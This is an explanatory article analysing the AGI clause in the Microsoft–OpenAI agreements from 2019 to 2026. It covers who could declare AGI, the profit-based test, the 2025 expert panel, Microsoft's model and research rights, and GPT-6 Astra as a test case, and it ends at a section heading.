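# The AGI clause and the 2032 term in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

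## The partnership and the original AGI clause, 2019 to 2025

Microsoft became the dominant investor in OpenAI in 2019. Under their contract, Microsoft would have no claim on technology that OpenAI developed after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI able to do most of the work that people do. These terms became known as the AGI clause. On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced a new agreement, under which an independent expert panel would check any OpenAI declaration of AGI and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run through 2032. Six months later, on 27 April 2026, they announced an amendment that replaced the agreement's AGI conditions with fixed dates and a cap on payments.

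Microsoft and OpenAI had a reason to think about when AGI would arrive, because their contract would change when it did. What the terms show about when the companies expected AGI depends on who could declare it, how much Microsoft would then lose, and what else they were negotiating when they rewrote the clause.

Much of the evidence about the early years comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. A federal court dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By then the case had put emails, memos and sworn testimony on the public record. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents but cautioned that the latest exhibits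 were a partial record selected to support Musk's side.

### The 2019 deal

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and first ran its experiments on Amazon's cloud. It moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in 2016, after Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated what he described to Elon Musk as a $50 million donation of computing over three years. In 2017 Microsoft declined to supply the 10,000 servers OpenAI wanted to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, because Microsoft's cloud executives thought the cost was too high. In internal emails from around January 2018, described by GeekWire, Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, recalled visiting OpenAI a year earlier and seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI".

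Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option for a second billion. OpenAI had by then set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit to raise money from investors while limiting their returns. Microsoft received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It also received approval rights over what the partnership agreement called "Major Decisions", including any change to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had together contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block any of them, a power that became important in 2025.

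OpenAI explained the licence in its announcement of 22 July 2019. It said that more powerful AI would take a lot of capital, and that raising it by building a product would have meant changing the lab's focus. OpenAI would therefore license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The quoted phrase implies that AGI itself was not for sale, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) begins *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* with it.

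The definition of AGI came from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is narrower than the everyday sense. Fortune (2019), reporting on the deal, described AGI as an attempt to get computers to learn new skills and complete varied tasks as humans can. A versatile system that needed constant human direction could fit Fortune's description but not the Charter's definition, which requires both autonomy and superior performance across most economically valuable work.

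The definition had obvious weaknesses as a contract term. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column on the dispute, asks whether anyone could test a system against it without deploying the system in the real world, and what a test would show if legal or ethical objections had slowed the system's use. It adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. The first problem is awkward for a clause about commercial rights, because if only wide deployment can show that a system outperforms people at most work, someone has to sell the system widely before anyone can establish that Microsoft has no right to sell it.

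### Who decided, and what Microsoft stood to lose

Under the original terms, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft had no seat on that board, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified in the Musk case that the company had "zero voting rights."

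Accounts differ on how an AGI declaration would have affected Microsoft's rights. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void, which suggests that Copilot and every other Microsoft product running on OpenAI's models would immediately have lost the rights they relied on. TechRepublic gives a milder version, in which Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had and risked losing only later ones. The milder version has better support. GeekWire, working from the court filings, also writes that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting on the testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, writes that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI technology after AGI, and that the 2025 restructuring added one. A licence to "pre-AGI" technology also fits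 this reading, since a model built before AGI would still be pre-AGI technology after AGI was reached.

On the milder reading, Microsoft's loss would have grown with time. In the first weeks after a declaration, Microsoft would have held models only slightly behind the best. It would then have fallen further behind with each release it could not use, and faster if AGI sped up OpenAI's research.

TechRepublic reports that the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. The wording leaves room for work that used nothing from OpenAI, and Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again* remarks that Microsoft was "sort-of" pursuing AGI, under the name "superintelligence", before the October 2025 agreement freed it to do so. But Microsoft had built its AI business on OpenAI's technology. If it lost access to the post-AGI models, it could not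 have used what it had learned from OpenAI to build its own, and would have had to start from a separate line of research.

The vague definition could hurt OpenAI as well as Microsoft. In his complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, Musk cited Microsoft's own scientists against both companies. They had written that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk also called Q*, a reported OpenAI project, an "even clearer and more striking example of AGI". If either system had counted as AGI, it would have fallen outside the licence. The allegation was a stretch, because the scientists had called GPT-4 incomplete. But it showed that a declaration of AGI, or a failure to make one, could end up in court.

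### Why both sides could accept it in 2019

The clause served OpenAI's mission by letting the nonprofit take Microsoft's money for research without having to give Microsoft the final product, AGI. The article *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was meant to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of emerging AI capabilities.

Microsoft's reasons for the deal appear in emails that GeekWire quotes, and almost none concern technology after AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" after examining how far Google was ahead in training models. Nadella forwarded the message to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI. Hood observed that the profit cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, so it hardly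 constrained anyone. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure sales than from capped profits.

With these motives, Microsoft gave up little by conceding the rights to AGI. It wanted to catch up with Google and sell cloud computing, and both gains would come well before any system outperformed people at most work. The concession is weak evidence that Microsoft thought AGI was far off, although Shum's remark from 2018 also suggests it did. Microsoft may have judged AGI unlikely at any date, or may have accepted the clause because OpenAI would not sign without it. At trial, Nadella described the early relationship as a loss-leader, in which Microsoft discounted computing in the hope of a marketing benefit.

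### The $100 billion test of 2023

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, bringing its total to about $13 billion. As its stake grew, Microsoft must have become less comfortable with a clause that depended on another company's reading of one sentence.

The 2023 agreement reportedly added a second test, called sufficient AGI. The news site The Information, quoted by Willison, described the test in December 2024 based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. AGI would count as achieved under this test only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

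The $100 billion figure was the sum of the limits that OpenAI's capped-profit structure placed on early investors' returns. The test therefore tied the end of Microsoft's access to the point when OpenAI's technology could pay those investors their maximum returns. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports, based on planning papers from the trial, that in early 2023 Microsoft was targeting a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested. A GeekWire report traces the $92 billion target to a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to its board. If the $92 billion and the $100 billion rest on the same caps, which neither report establishes, then the test mostly measured whether OpenAI could pay Microsoft.

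Because the quoted passage refers to "ability", a system would pass if it could generate the profits, whether or not OpenAI had yet earned any of them. This follows from the clause's purpose. If OpenAI had needed to earn the money first, Microsoft would have kept receiving new models through all the years it took to earn $100 billion, and AGI could have existed for much of that time without affecting the licence. A test of ability can be met as soon as the technology exists, but it relies on a forecast instead of recorded profits, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in what that forecast should be.

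The Decoder, an AI news site, took the test as a sign that contractual AGI could be many years away, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. That reasoning is sound if the test requires profits already earned, but much weaker if it requires only the ability to earn them, because a lab could in principle build a system of enormous commercial value while still running at a loss. Still, OpenAI's entire revenue in 2023 was $2 billion, so it would have needed strong evidence to claim that its newest system could produce fifty times that in profit.

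Reports also disagree on how the two tests fitted together. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft could lose its rights once OpenAI declared AGI *or* once the technology reached the profit threshold, which would have given OpenAI two ways out of the licence. The Information reported that AGI would be achieved *only* when the systems had the required ability, which makes the threshold a limit on the board's power. The second version rests on investor documents and better explains the negotiation, because Microsoft was bringing $10 billion and had good reason to ask for protection against an early declaration rather than a second way of losing its rights.

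### The 2030 date

One source told The Information, according to The Decoder, that the old contract also gave Microsoft access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

Taken literally, this would mean that the AGI clause had no effect for most of the decade. A declaration of AGI in 2026, for example, would not have changed Microsoft's rights to models made in 2027. This seems inconsistent with Nadella's testimony and the court filings, according to which Microsoft would lose its rights to new technology at AGI, and a single unnamed source is weaker evidence than either. The source may have been describing the practical effect, since the $100 billion threshold meant that Microsoft could expect to receive everything up to 2030 anyway. On either reading, the old terms extended no later than 2030. Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 agreement run two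 years longer.

### Why the companies reopened the contract

In November 2023 Microsoft learned how little influence it had over the people who could declare AGI. OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott to tell them 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. Altman returned within five days, after Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. The dispute was about Altman's conduct and did not directly involve the AGI clause. But the same directors had the power to declare AGI, and they had just shown that they would make a major decision without consulting their largest investor.

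OpenAI's need for money forced a renegotiation. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. It planned a recapitalization that would convert it into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) with ordinary shares. Because this changed OpenAI's structure, it was a Major Decision under the 2019 agreement. Wetter testified in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights covered it.

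OpenAI also faced a deadline, because a financing round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of the year. According to GeekWire, the recapitalization could not proceed without Microsoft, so neither could the funding.

The recapitalization also directly affected the AGI terms. The $100 billion figure in the sufficient AGI test came from the caps on investors' profits, and ordinary shares have no cap. Without the caps, there would be no "maximum total profits" for a system to be able to generate. This inference from the reported wording suggests that the parties would have had to revisit the test even if they had been content with it. Late in 2024 they were reportedly considering dropping the AGI clause altogether.

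OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft, because its board could declare AGI or let Microsoft believe that it might. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out that this could help OpenAI leave the contract or negotiate a better one. This threat was harder to carry out than Microsoft's, which required only withholding a signature as the SoftBank deadline approached. OpenAI would have had to defend a declaration under a vague definition of AGI and, if The Information's account is right, a $100 billion threshold.

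AGI was one of several subjects in the talks. Futurism, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Microsoft demanded a bigger stake in the restructured company, while OpenAI wanted to keep Microsoft from the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI had agreed to buy. OpenAI also wanted computing power from other suppliers. In June 2024, it had needed an exception from Microsoft to sign a $10 billion deal with Oracle, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*.

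Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation favoured Microsoft because its claim to a capped sum would convert into a larger share of the company. Any concession on AGI in the final agreement may therefore have been made in exchange for another term under negotiation, so it is risky to treat the AGI terms alone as evidence of when the companies expected AGI to arrive.

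The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to finish the deal. In a joint statement that Microsoft posted, they called the memorandum non-binding and disclosed no terms. The memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, which the SoftBank round diluted to 27 percent. The recapitalization closed on 28 October. OpenAI (2025) announced the definitive agreement that day and listed Microsoft's support for the new corporate structure first.

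The October terms were still in force on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the announcements did not change their relationship, but they amended their agreement two months later.

| Date | Version | Terms on AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | First contract, with a $1 billion investment | Licence covers "pre-AGI" technology; OpenAI's board declares AGI | Willison; TechRepublic |
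| March 2021 | Second investment, up to $2 billion | Technology after AGI stays outside Microsoft's rights | GeekWire; Piedmont Exedra |
| January 2023 | Third investment, $10 billion | Reported addition of the sufficient AGI test, about $100 billion; reported access to technology developed by 2030 | Willison; The Decoder |
| 28 October 2025 | New agreement, with the recapitalization | Expert panel verifies a declaration; model and product rights through 2032 | Willison; GeekWire |
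| 27 April 2026 | Amendment | Fixed dates and a payment cap replace the published AGI conditions; the 2032 date stays | Willison |

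## How AGI was to be declared and verified under the October 2025 agreement

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could decide by itself that AGI had arrived. Under the new agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would verify or reject the declaration. Verification would change what Microsoft could use and what OpenAI had to pay.

### From declaration to verification

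In the companies' joint announcement, OpenAI wrote that its declaration of AGI "will now be verified by an independent expert panel". Under that wording, only OpenAI can start the process. Microsoft has no stated right to ask the panel for a ruling, and the panel has no stated power to act on its own. The same agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, but the published terms gave it no way to bring its own system before the panel. This probably did Microsoft little harm, because most of the changes that follow AGI are unfavorable to it.

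The announcement does not explain what counts as a declaration, but a casual remark apparently doesn't qualify. According to The Daily Star, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had not really noticed. Verified AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, but in February 2026 the companies confirmed that the payments were continuing on the same terms. Presumably OpenAI had never made a formal declaration.

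The companies also did not describe what happens if the panel rejects a declaration. The contract would presumably carry on as before, but unless it limits repeat declarations, OpenAI could submit each new flagship model until the panel accepted one.

If the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached, the revenue share would end, as would Microsoft's research rights if they had not already expired in 2030. Other terms in the announcement have different triggers. Microsoft's exclusive rights last until AGI, with no mention of the panel, and limits on the computing power Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology apply "prior to AGI being declared". On a literal reading, a declaration that the panel later rejected could free Microsoft from those limits while OpenAI kept paying the revenue share. However, the announcement is only a summary, and the full contract may well use one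 defined term throughout.

### The missing rules

In *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) asked who would choose the experts, but OpenAI declined to give her any details. About a week after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the lack of information about the panel's criteria and members. Another Decoder article, *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, states that the two companies would appoint the panel. That is plausible, because parties to a contract usually pick their own experts, but the announcement does not mention appointments and omits most of what a lawyer would need to predict the result.

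| Missing from the announcement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Members, and who appoints them | If each company picks one expert and those two pick a third, the third may decide the case alone |
| The test | The panel could run its own experiments, rely on existing benchmarks or look at how customers use the system |
| Burden of proof | If OpenAI has to prove AGI, an undecided panel leaves Microsoft's rights in place; if Microsoft has to disprove it, an undecided panel ends some of them |
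| Access to evidence | OpenAI holds the unreleased models and most of the usage data |
| Deadlines | While the panel deliberates, OpenAI keeps paying and Microsoft keeps its research rights |
| Appeals | The losing company may or may not be able to take the question to court |

OpenAI later published rules of this kind for safety assessments of its models by outside organisations. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. Those assessments are partly meant to reassure the public, whereas the AGI panel would have settled a commercial question between two companies, and companies normally keep such terms confidential. Still, Microsoft and OpenAI are large enough that their investors and customers also had a stake in the answer.

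### Which definition the panel would have applied

The Musk trial put the 36-page 2019 contract on the record. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which matches the Charter's almost word for word, except that it says "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter says "systems". But the contract is six years older than the panel, and the companies had reportedly added the $100 billion test for sufficient AGI in the meantime.

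In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies wrote that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). So the contract contained a definition, although the companies had not disclosed it with the October terms.

It is not known whether the $100 billion test was still part of that definition. The February statement rules out a change since October 2025, but the companies could have dropped the test that month, when they rewrote the agreement. They had a reason to drop it, because the recapitalization abolished the profit caps on which the figure was based. They could also have kept the figure without the caps. If the test remained, the panel would have needed accountants and industry analysts to assess a forecast of $100 billion in profits, as well as AI researchers to judge whether a system outperforms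 people at a task.

### Incentives to declare, delay or dispute

Field writes that under the old terms, OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an obvious incentive to delay that. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) says Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

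A panel makes a premature declaration riskier for OpenAI. Suppose that verification is worth G to OpenAI, that a rejection would cost it L in credibility, and that the procedure itself costs C. If the panel would verify the claim with probability p, a declaration pays on average when

pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0, which is the same as p > (L + C) / (G + L).

When the board decided alone, the chance of success, p, was close to 1 unless a court intervened, so declaring AGI was worthwhile whenever G was larger than C. With a panel, and with made-up values of 10 for G, 4 for L and 1 for C, declaring AGI is worthwhile for OpenAI only if p is above 5/14, or about 36 percent. OpenAI therefore no longer has a reason to make weak claims that fall below this threshold, even if they were worth making under the old terms.

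The October agreement also reduced G. Microsoft keeps its model and product rights through 2032 whatever the panel decides, so OpenAI can no longer use a declaration to cut Microsoft off from its best models. OpenAI would now gain mostly by keeping the roughly 20 percent of revenue it was sending Microsoft. That part of G grows with OpenAI's sales. The value of ending Microsoft's research rights early shrinks as 2030 approaches, because those rights expire then anyway.

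L was probably large in early 2026, because OpenAI was preparing to sell stock to the public and a rejection by independent experts would have been awkward to explain to investors. But The Daily Star cites a report by The Information that Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. If Amazon's contract also relied on the panel's verdict, which nobody has reported, one successful declaration could have brought in Amazon's money and stopped the payments to Microsoft.

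OpenAI also controlled when to submit a claim. Waiting would prolong its payments, but a stronger model would be more likely to convince the panel. OpenAI therefore had reason to delay a borderline claim until it had a clear one, so a verified declaration might have come well after the first system that met the definition.

Microsoft gained from delay on nearly every term, but its stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI gave it less reason to care than it once had. For each dollar of revenue share that stopped, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income, but its stake would be worth about 27 cents more, before tax. The net loss of about 73 cents still gave it plenty of reason to contest a declaration.

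Nadella's public remarks suggest how Microsoft might have argued. In a February 2025 podcast, quoted in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, he described claiming an AGI milestone for oneself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Daily Star adds that his real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent. Even a very capable system would fail that test for years, because businesses take time to adopt new technology. But the 2019 definition does not mention growth, and a panel applying it would have had little reason to require it.

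Nolan rightly calls the panel a win for Microsoft, but OpenAI benefited too. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI alone, under a vague definition and with billions of dollars at stake, Microsoft would very likely have sued, and OpenAI would have spent years unsure whether its declaration would stand. A verdict from independent experts would be much harder to challenge.

### Expert determination and arbitration

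How much harder depends on the panel's legal status. Contracts often send a technical question to an outside specialist, which lawyers call expert determination. For instance, many agreements for the sale of a company have an accounting firm settle disputes between the buyer and seller over its final accounts.

Arbitration is closer to a private trial. Arbitrators hear evidence and argument from both sides and can decide an entire legal dispute. An expert answers a narrower question and can usually investigate it without a hearing, unless the contract requires one. Delaware's Court of Chancery drew roughly this distinction in *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018), describing an expert's job as using specialist knowledge to resolve a specified issue of fact.

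Courts rarely overturn either an arbitrator's award or an expert's decision, but for different reasons. The US Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award for fraud, evident partiality or serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake of law or fact. An expert's decision binds the parties because they agreed that it would, so a court asks whether the expert did what the contract required. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, the English Court of Appeal refused to reopen a sales figure determined by independent accountants, because they had answered the question the parties gave them. On this approach, a mistaken decision still binds the parties unless the expert answered the wrong question. Many contracts add an exception for obvious errors.

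The phrase "expert panel" suggests expert determination, though the contract may give the panel the powers of arbitrators, and the announcement does not state which law governs the contract. The difference matters because the AGI question involves both facts and the meaning of words. Experts can test whether a model prepares tax returns better than accountants do, but whether "economically valuable work" includes plumbing is a question of contract interpretation, which courts tend to decide themselves unless the parties have clearly assigned it to someone else. If the panel had verified AGI after leaving out physical work, Microsoft could have argued in court that the panel had answered the wrong question. That argument would have been much weaker if the panel members had been arbitrators with authority over the whole dispute.

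### Wind speeds and drug approvals

The insurance industry has moved away from triggers that need this much interpretation. The Daily Star's column compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to investors to pass on the risk of rare disasters. Investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The early agreements were opaque, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought a five-year legal battle over what was covered. Newer bonds rely more on facts that are easy to observe. For example, a bond might pay out if the wind reaches a certain speed at a certain place, rather than if the industry's total losses are large enough.

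A measured trigger also has a drawback, which insurers call basis risk. A slow storm can flood a city without reaching the wind speed required for a catastrophe bond to pay the insurer. Insurers accept some of this risk in return for certainty about when the bond pays. OpenAI and Microsoft could have made the same trade by choosing a benchmark score or a level of revenue, though either might have been reached long before or long after AGI. The $100 billion test was a partial step in that direction, but it relied on a forecast that the companies could still dispute.

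The column's second comparison is with biotechnology mergers. When a buyer and a seller disagree about the value of an experimental drug, they often agree on an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves it by a certain date. The agency has its own rules and evidence requirements, and it would rule on the drug even without the merger. No public authority certifies AGI. The panel would have existed only because two companies needed an answer, and it would have had to work out much of the standard as it went, so it would have resembled a property valuer more than a drug regulator.

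### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the April amendment had removed the AGI conditions, so no panel had to rule on it. The model is still a good test of the definition because OpenAI said it likely marked the onset of AGI, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the October terms, his answer could have affected Microsoft's income.

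A panel asked to rule on Astra would have had plenty of evidence but no agreed way to weigh it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed and concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AGI claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed one of these tests. They listed ten tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. A panel could adopt that list, but the published terms do not refer to it.

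The first argument would be over the word "autonomous". Astra operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, and carries out multi-step work. An expert who favoured OpenAI's case could point out that it no longer needs a special connection to each program. A sceptic could quote Brockman's interview with the newsletter Stratechery. *OpenAI总裁* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports him saying that companies still need guardrails, supervision and tracking for these systems. The OpenAI side might answer that employers supervise people too.

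The phrase "outperforms humans" is no easier to assess. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must infer the goal without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That is impressive compared with an ordinary person, but employers pay for skilled work, and the definition does not specify which humans count. Astra also scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which measures computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These scores measure how much of each benchmark Astra completed, so they cannot show whether it outperforms humans without a human score on the same tasks.

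The results also depend on the setup. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, measured 62.7 percent with its standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The higher figure seems fairer for a commercial contract, since customers would use whatever setup works best. An opponent could reply that the lower figure comes from the software ARC Prize uses to compare every developer's models. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

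The largest disagreement would probably be over "most economically valuable work". Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the value of all human work comes from tasks a person can do at a computer, and that Astra outperforms people at 70 percent of those tasks by value. If all work counts, Astra outperforms people at only 42 percent of it (0.6 × 0.7) and doesn't meet the definition. If only cognitive work counts, the figure is 70 percent and Astra easily meets it. Nolan, describing OpenAI's public definition, mentions "cognitive tasks", but the definitions in the Charter and the 2019 contract don't include the word "cognitive", so two experts who agreed about everything Astra could do might still disagree about whether it met the definition.

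They could also disagree about which system was being judged. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased model more capable than Astra generated the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society cautions that what several systems achieve together does not show what Astra can do alone. That objection is strong under the 2019 wording, which refers to "a highly autonomous system", but the Charter uses the plural "systems", which would have let OpenAI argue that the whole collection counted.

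In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already written in March 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, and that the first such system would be one step in a gradual progression. A contract that stops payments when AGI is verified needs a particular day, even if that description of the technology is accurate.

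### How likely AGI had to be for a panel to make sense

The companies evidently thought a dispute over AGI was worth preventing, but that would make sense even if they gave AGI only a modest probability. Suppose that a fight over a declaration would cost them $1 billion in legal fees, delay and lost business, and that negotiating and running a panel would cost $20 million. The panel would then be worth having if the chance of such a fight over the life of the agreement exceeded 2 percent. These figures are invented, but with so much revenue at stake, the real threshold was probably also low.

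A dispute could also arise without AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, which it could have done even if no system came close to the definition. Even a Microsoft executive who was certain that AGI would not arrive before 2032 would therefore have wanted the panel.

Knowing whether the companies had already appointed the experts would reveal more about when they expect AGI. Finding experts, paying them and keeping them free of conflicts of interest makes sense if a declaration might come within a year or two. A clause that postpones this work until OpenAI declares AGI is easy to include and is compatible with nearly any expected date.

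## What Microsoft could use, and until when

If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have kept the right to use OpenAI's models but lost the right to learn how OpenAI made them. The October 2025 agreement set different end dates for different types of Microsoft's rights, and some press accounts confuse them. The best source is the companies' joint announcement, which Microsoft (2025) attached to a report to US securities regulators, so Microsoft's lawyers presumably checked the wording.

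### Models and products through 2032

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032, two years past the end date Microsoft (2025) had given for the old contract. The rights also covered post-AGI models, in OpenAI's words "with appropriate safety guardrails".

Microsoft could do much more with OpenAI's models than an ordinary customer, who sends requests and gets answers back. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Nadella said that Microsoft would keep training the models further on its own data. His example was an Excel agent, for which Microsoft had taught a GPT model to use the program's formulas and tools directly instead of working from an image of the spreadsheet. Nadella also said that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's chip program, and agreed that consumer hardware was the only OpenAI technology it could not have.

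In BG2's podcast interview *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, recorded the week of the deal, Satya Nadella said that royalty-free access for seven more years was "kind of like having a frontier model for free". A frontier model is one of the most capable available. Microsoft still had to pay for the computers to run it.

The companies did not define "appropriate safety guardrails" or name anyone to judge them. The guardrails might only require Microsoft to use OpenAI's filters and monitoring, or they might let OpenAI hold back a post-AGI model until Microsoft met its security conditions. Because the licence had a fixed end date, every month spent arguing over the guardrails would have used up a month of Microsoft's access.

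It is also unclear whether Microsoft could keep running its existing OpenAI models after 2032. Rights that last "through 2032" would normally end for old and new models alike. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, co-interviewer Dylan Patel asked Nadella what Microsoft would do in seven years, when "you no longer have access to OpenAI models". Nadella described the research team he was building and did not dispute the premise. That is some evidence that all access would stop, but he may have ignored the detail.

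### What counted as research

Research rights lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and gave models meant only for internal deployment or research as an example. They excluded the following:

- model architecture, which is the design of the neural network
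- weights, the numbers that the network learns during training
- inference code, which runs the finished model
- fine-tuning code, which adapts it through further training
- data center hardware and software

Microsoft kept its rights to everything on this list, but the companies gave no separate end date for them. The rights to weights and architecture presumably last until 2032, since a licence to a model is of little use without them. The date is less certain for data center technology, which is neither a model nor obviously a product.

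With the items on the list, Microsoft could run a finished model, adapt it and build it into Office. Working out how to make the next one would be much harder, because the weights don't show how OpenAI selected its training data or which experiments failed. The definition of research doesn't explicitly include or exclude code for the original training run. That code was probably research, because the companies specifically exempted fine-tuning code.

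Internal models are harder to classify because the companies said that a model meant only for internal use was research, but that architecture and weights, which make up most of a model, were not. The announcement introduces the exclusions with "Beyond that," which suggests that they apply to everything except internal models. The most sensible reading is that weights counted as research only if they belonged to an internal model. Listing internal models as research would have had little point if all weights were excluded.

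### If OpenAI kept its best models internal

This detail could determine whether Microsoft got OpenAI's best technology. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic already had one such model, Model 2, in August. Its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

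Under the October terms, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's internal models only until AGI was verified or 2030 ended. After that, it would have received only the models OpenAI released, while OpenAI's own researchers might have been using models a year ahead of those.

The first AGI might have been an internal model, in which case the panel's verdict would have ended Microsoft's rights to the system the panel had just examined. Microsoft's post-AGI rights would have covered later models, but only those that OpenAI chose to release.

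The companies could also have disagreed about which models were "intended" for internal use. Mills describes laboratories struggling to make finished models safe enough for the public. If OpenAI trained a model to sell and then withheld it as too dangerous, it could argue that the model was now for internal use only. Microsoft could reply that "intended" referred to the plan when training began.

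Mills also mentions a possible compromise: laboratories keep their strongest models in-house but let customers benefit from them through products for science or business. Microsoft would have had a good claim to such a model, because a model that serves paying customers is not purely internal. OpenAI might have answered that handing over the weights would defeat the purpose of keeping the model in-house, and for a post-AGI model it could also have cited the safety guardrails.

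OpenAI would have had to give up sales to keep a model from Microsoft, so it had little reason to withhold one just to do that. But if it was already withholding models for safety, keeping them from Microsoft would not have meant giving up any more sales. It is unknown whether these rules still applied when Mills published her article, because the companies did not mention research rights when they announced the April 2026 amendment.

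### Exclusivity until AGI

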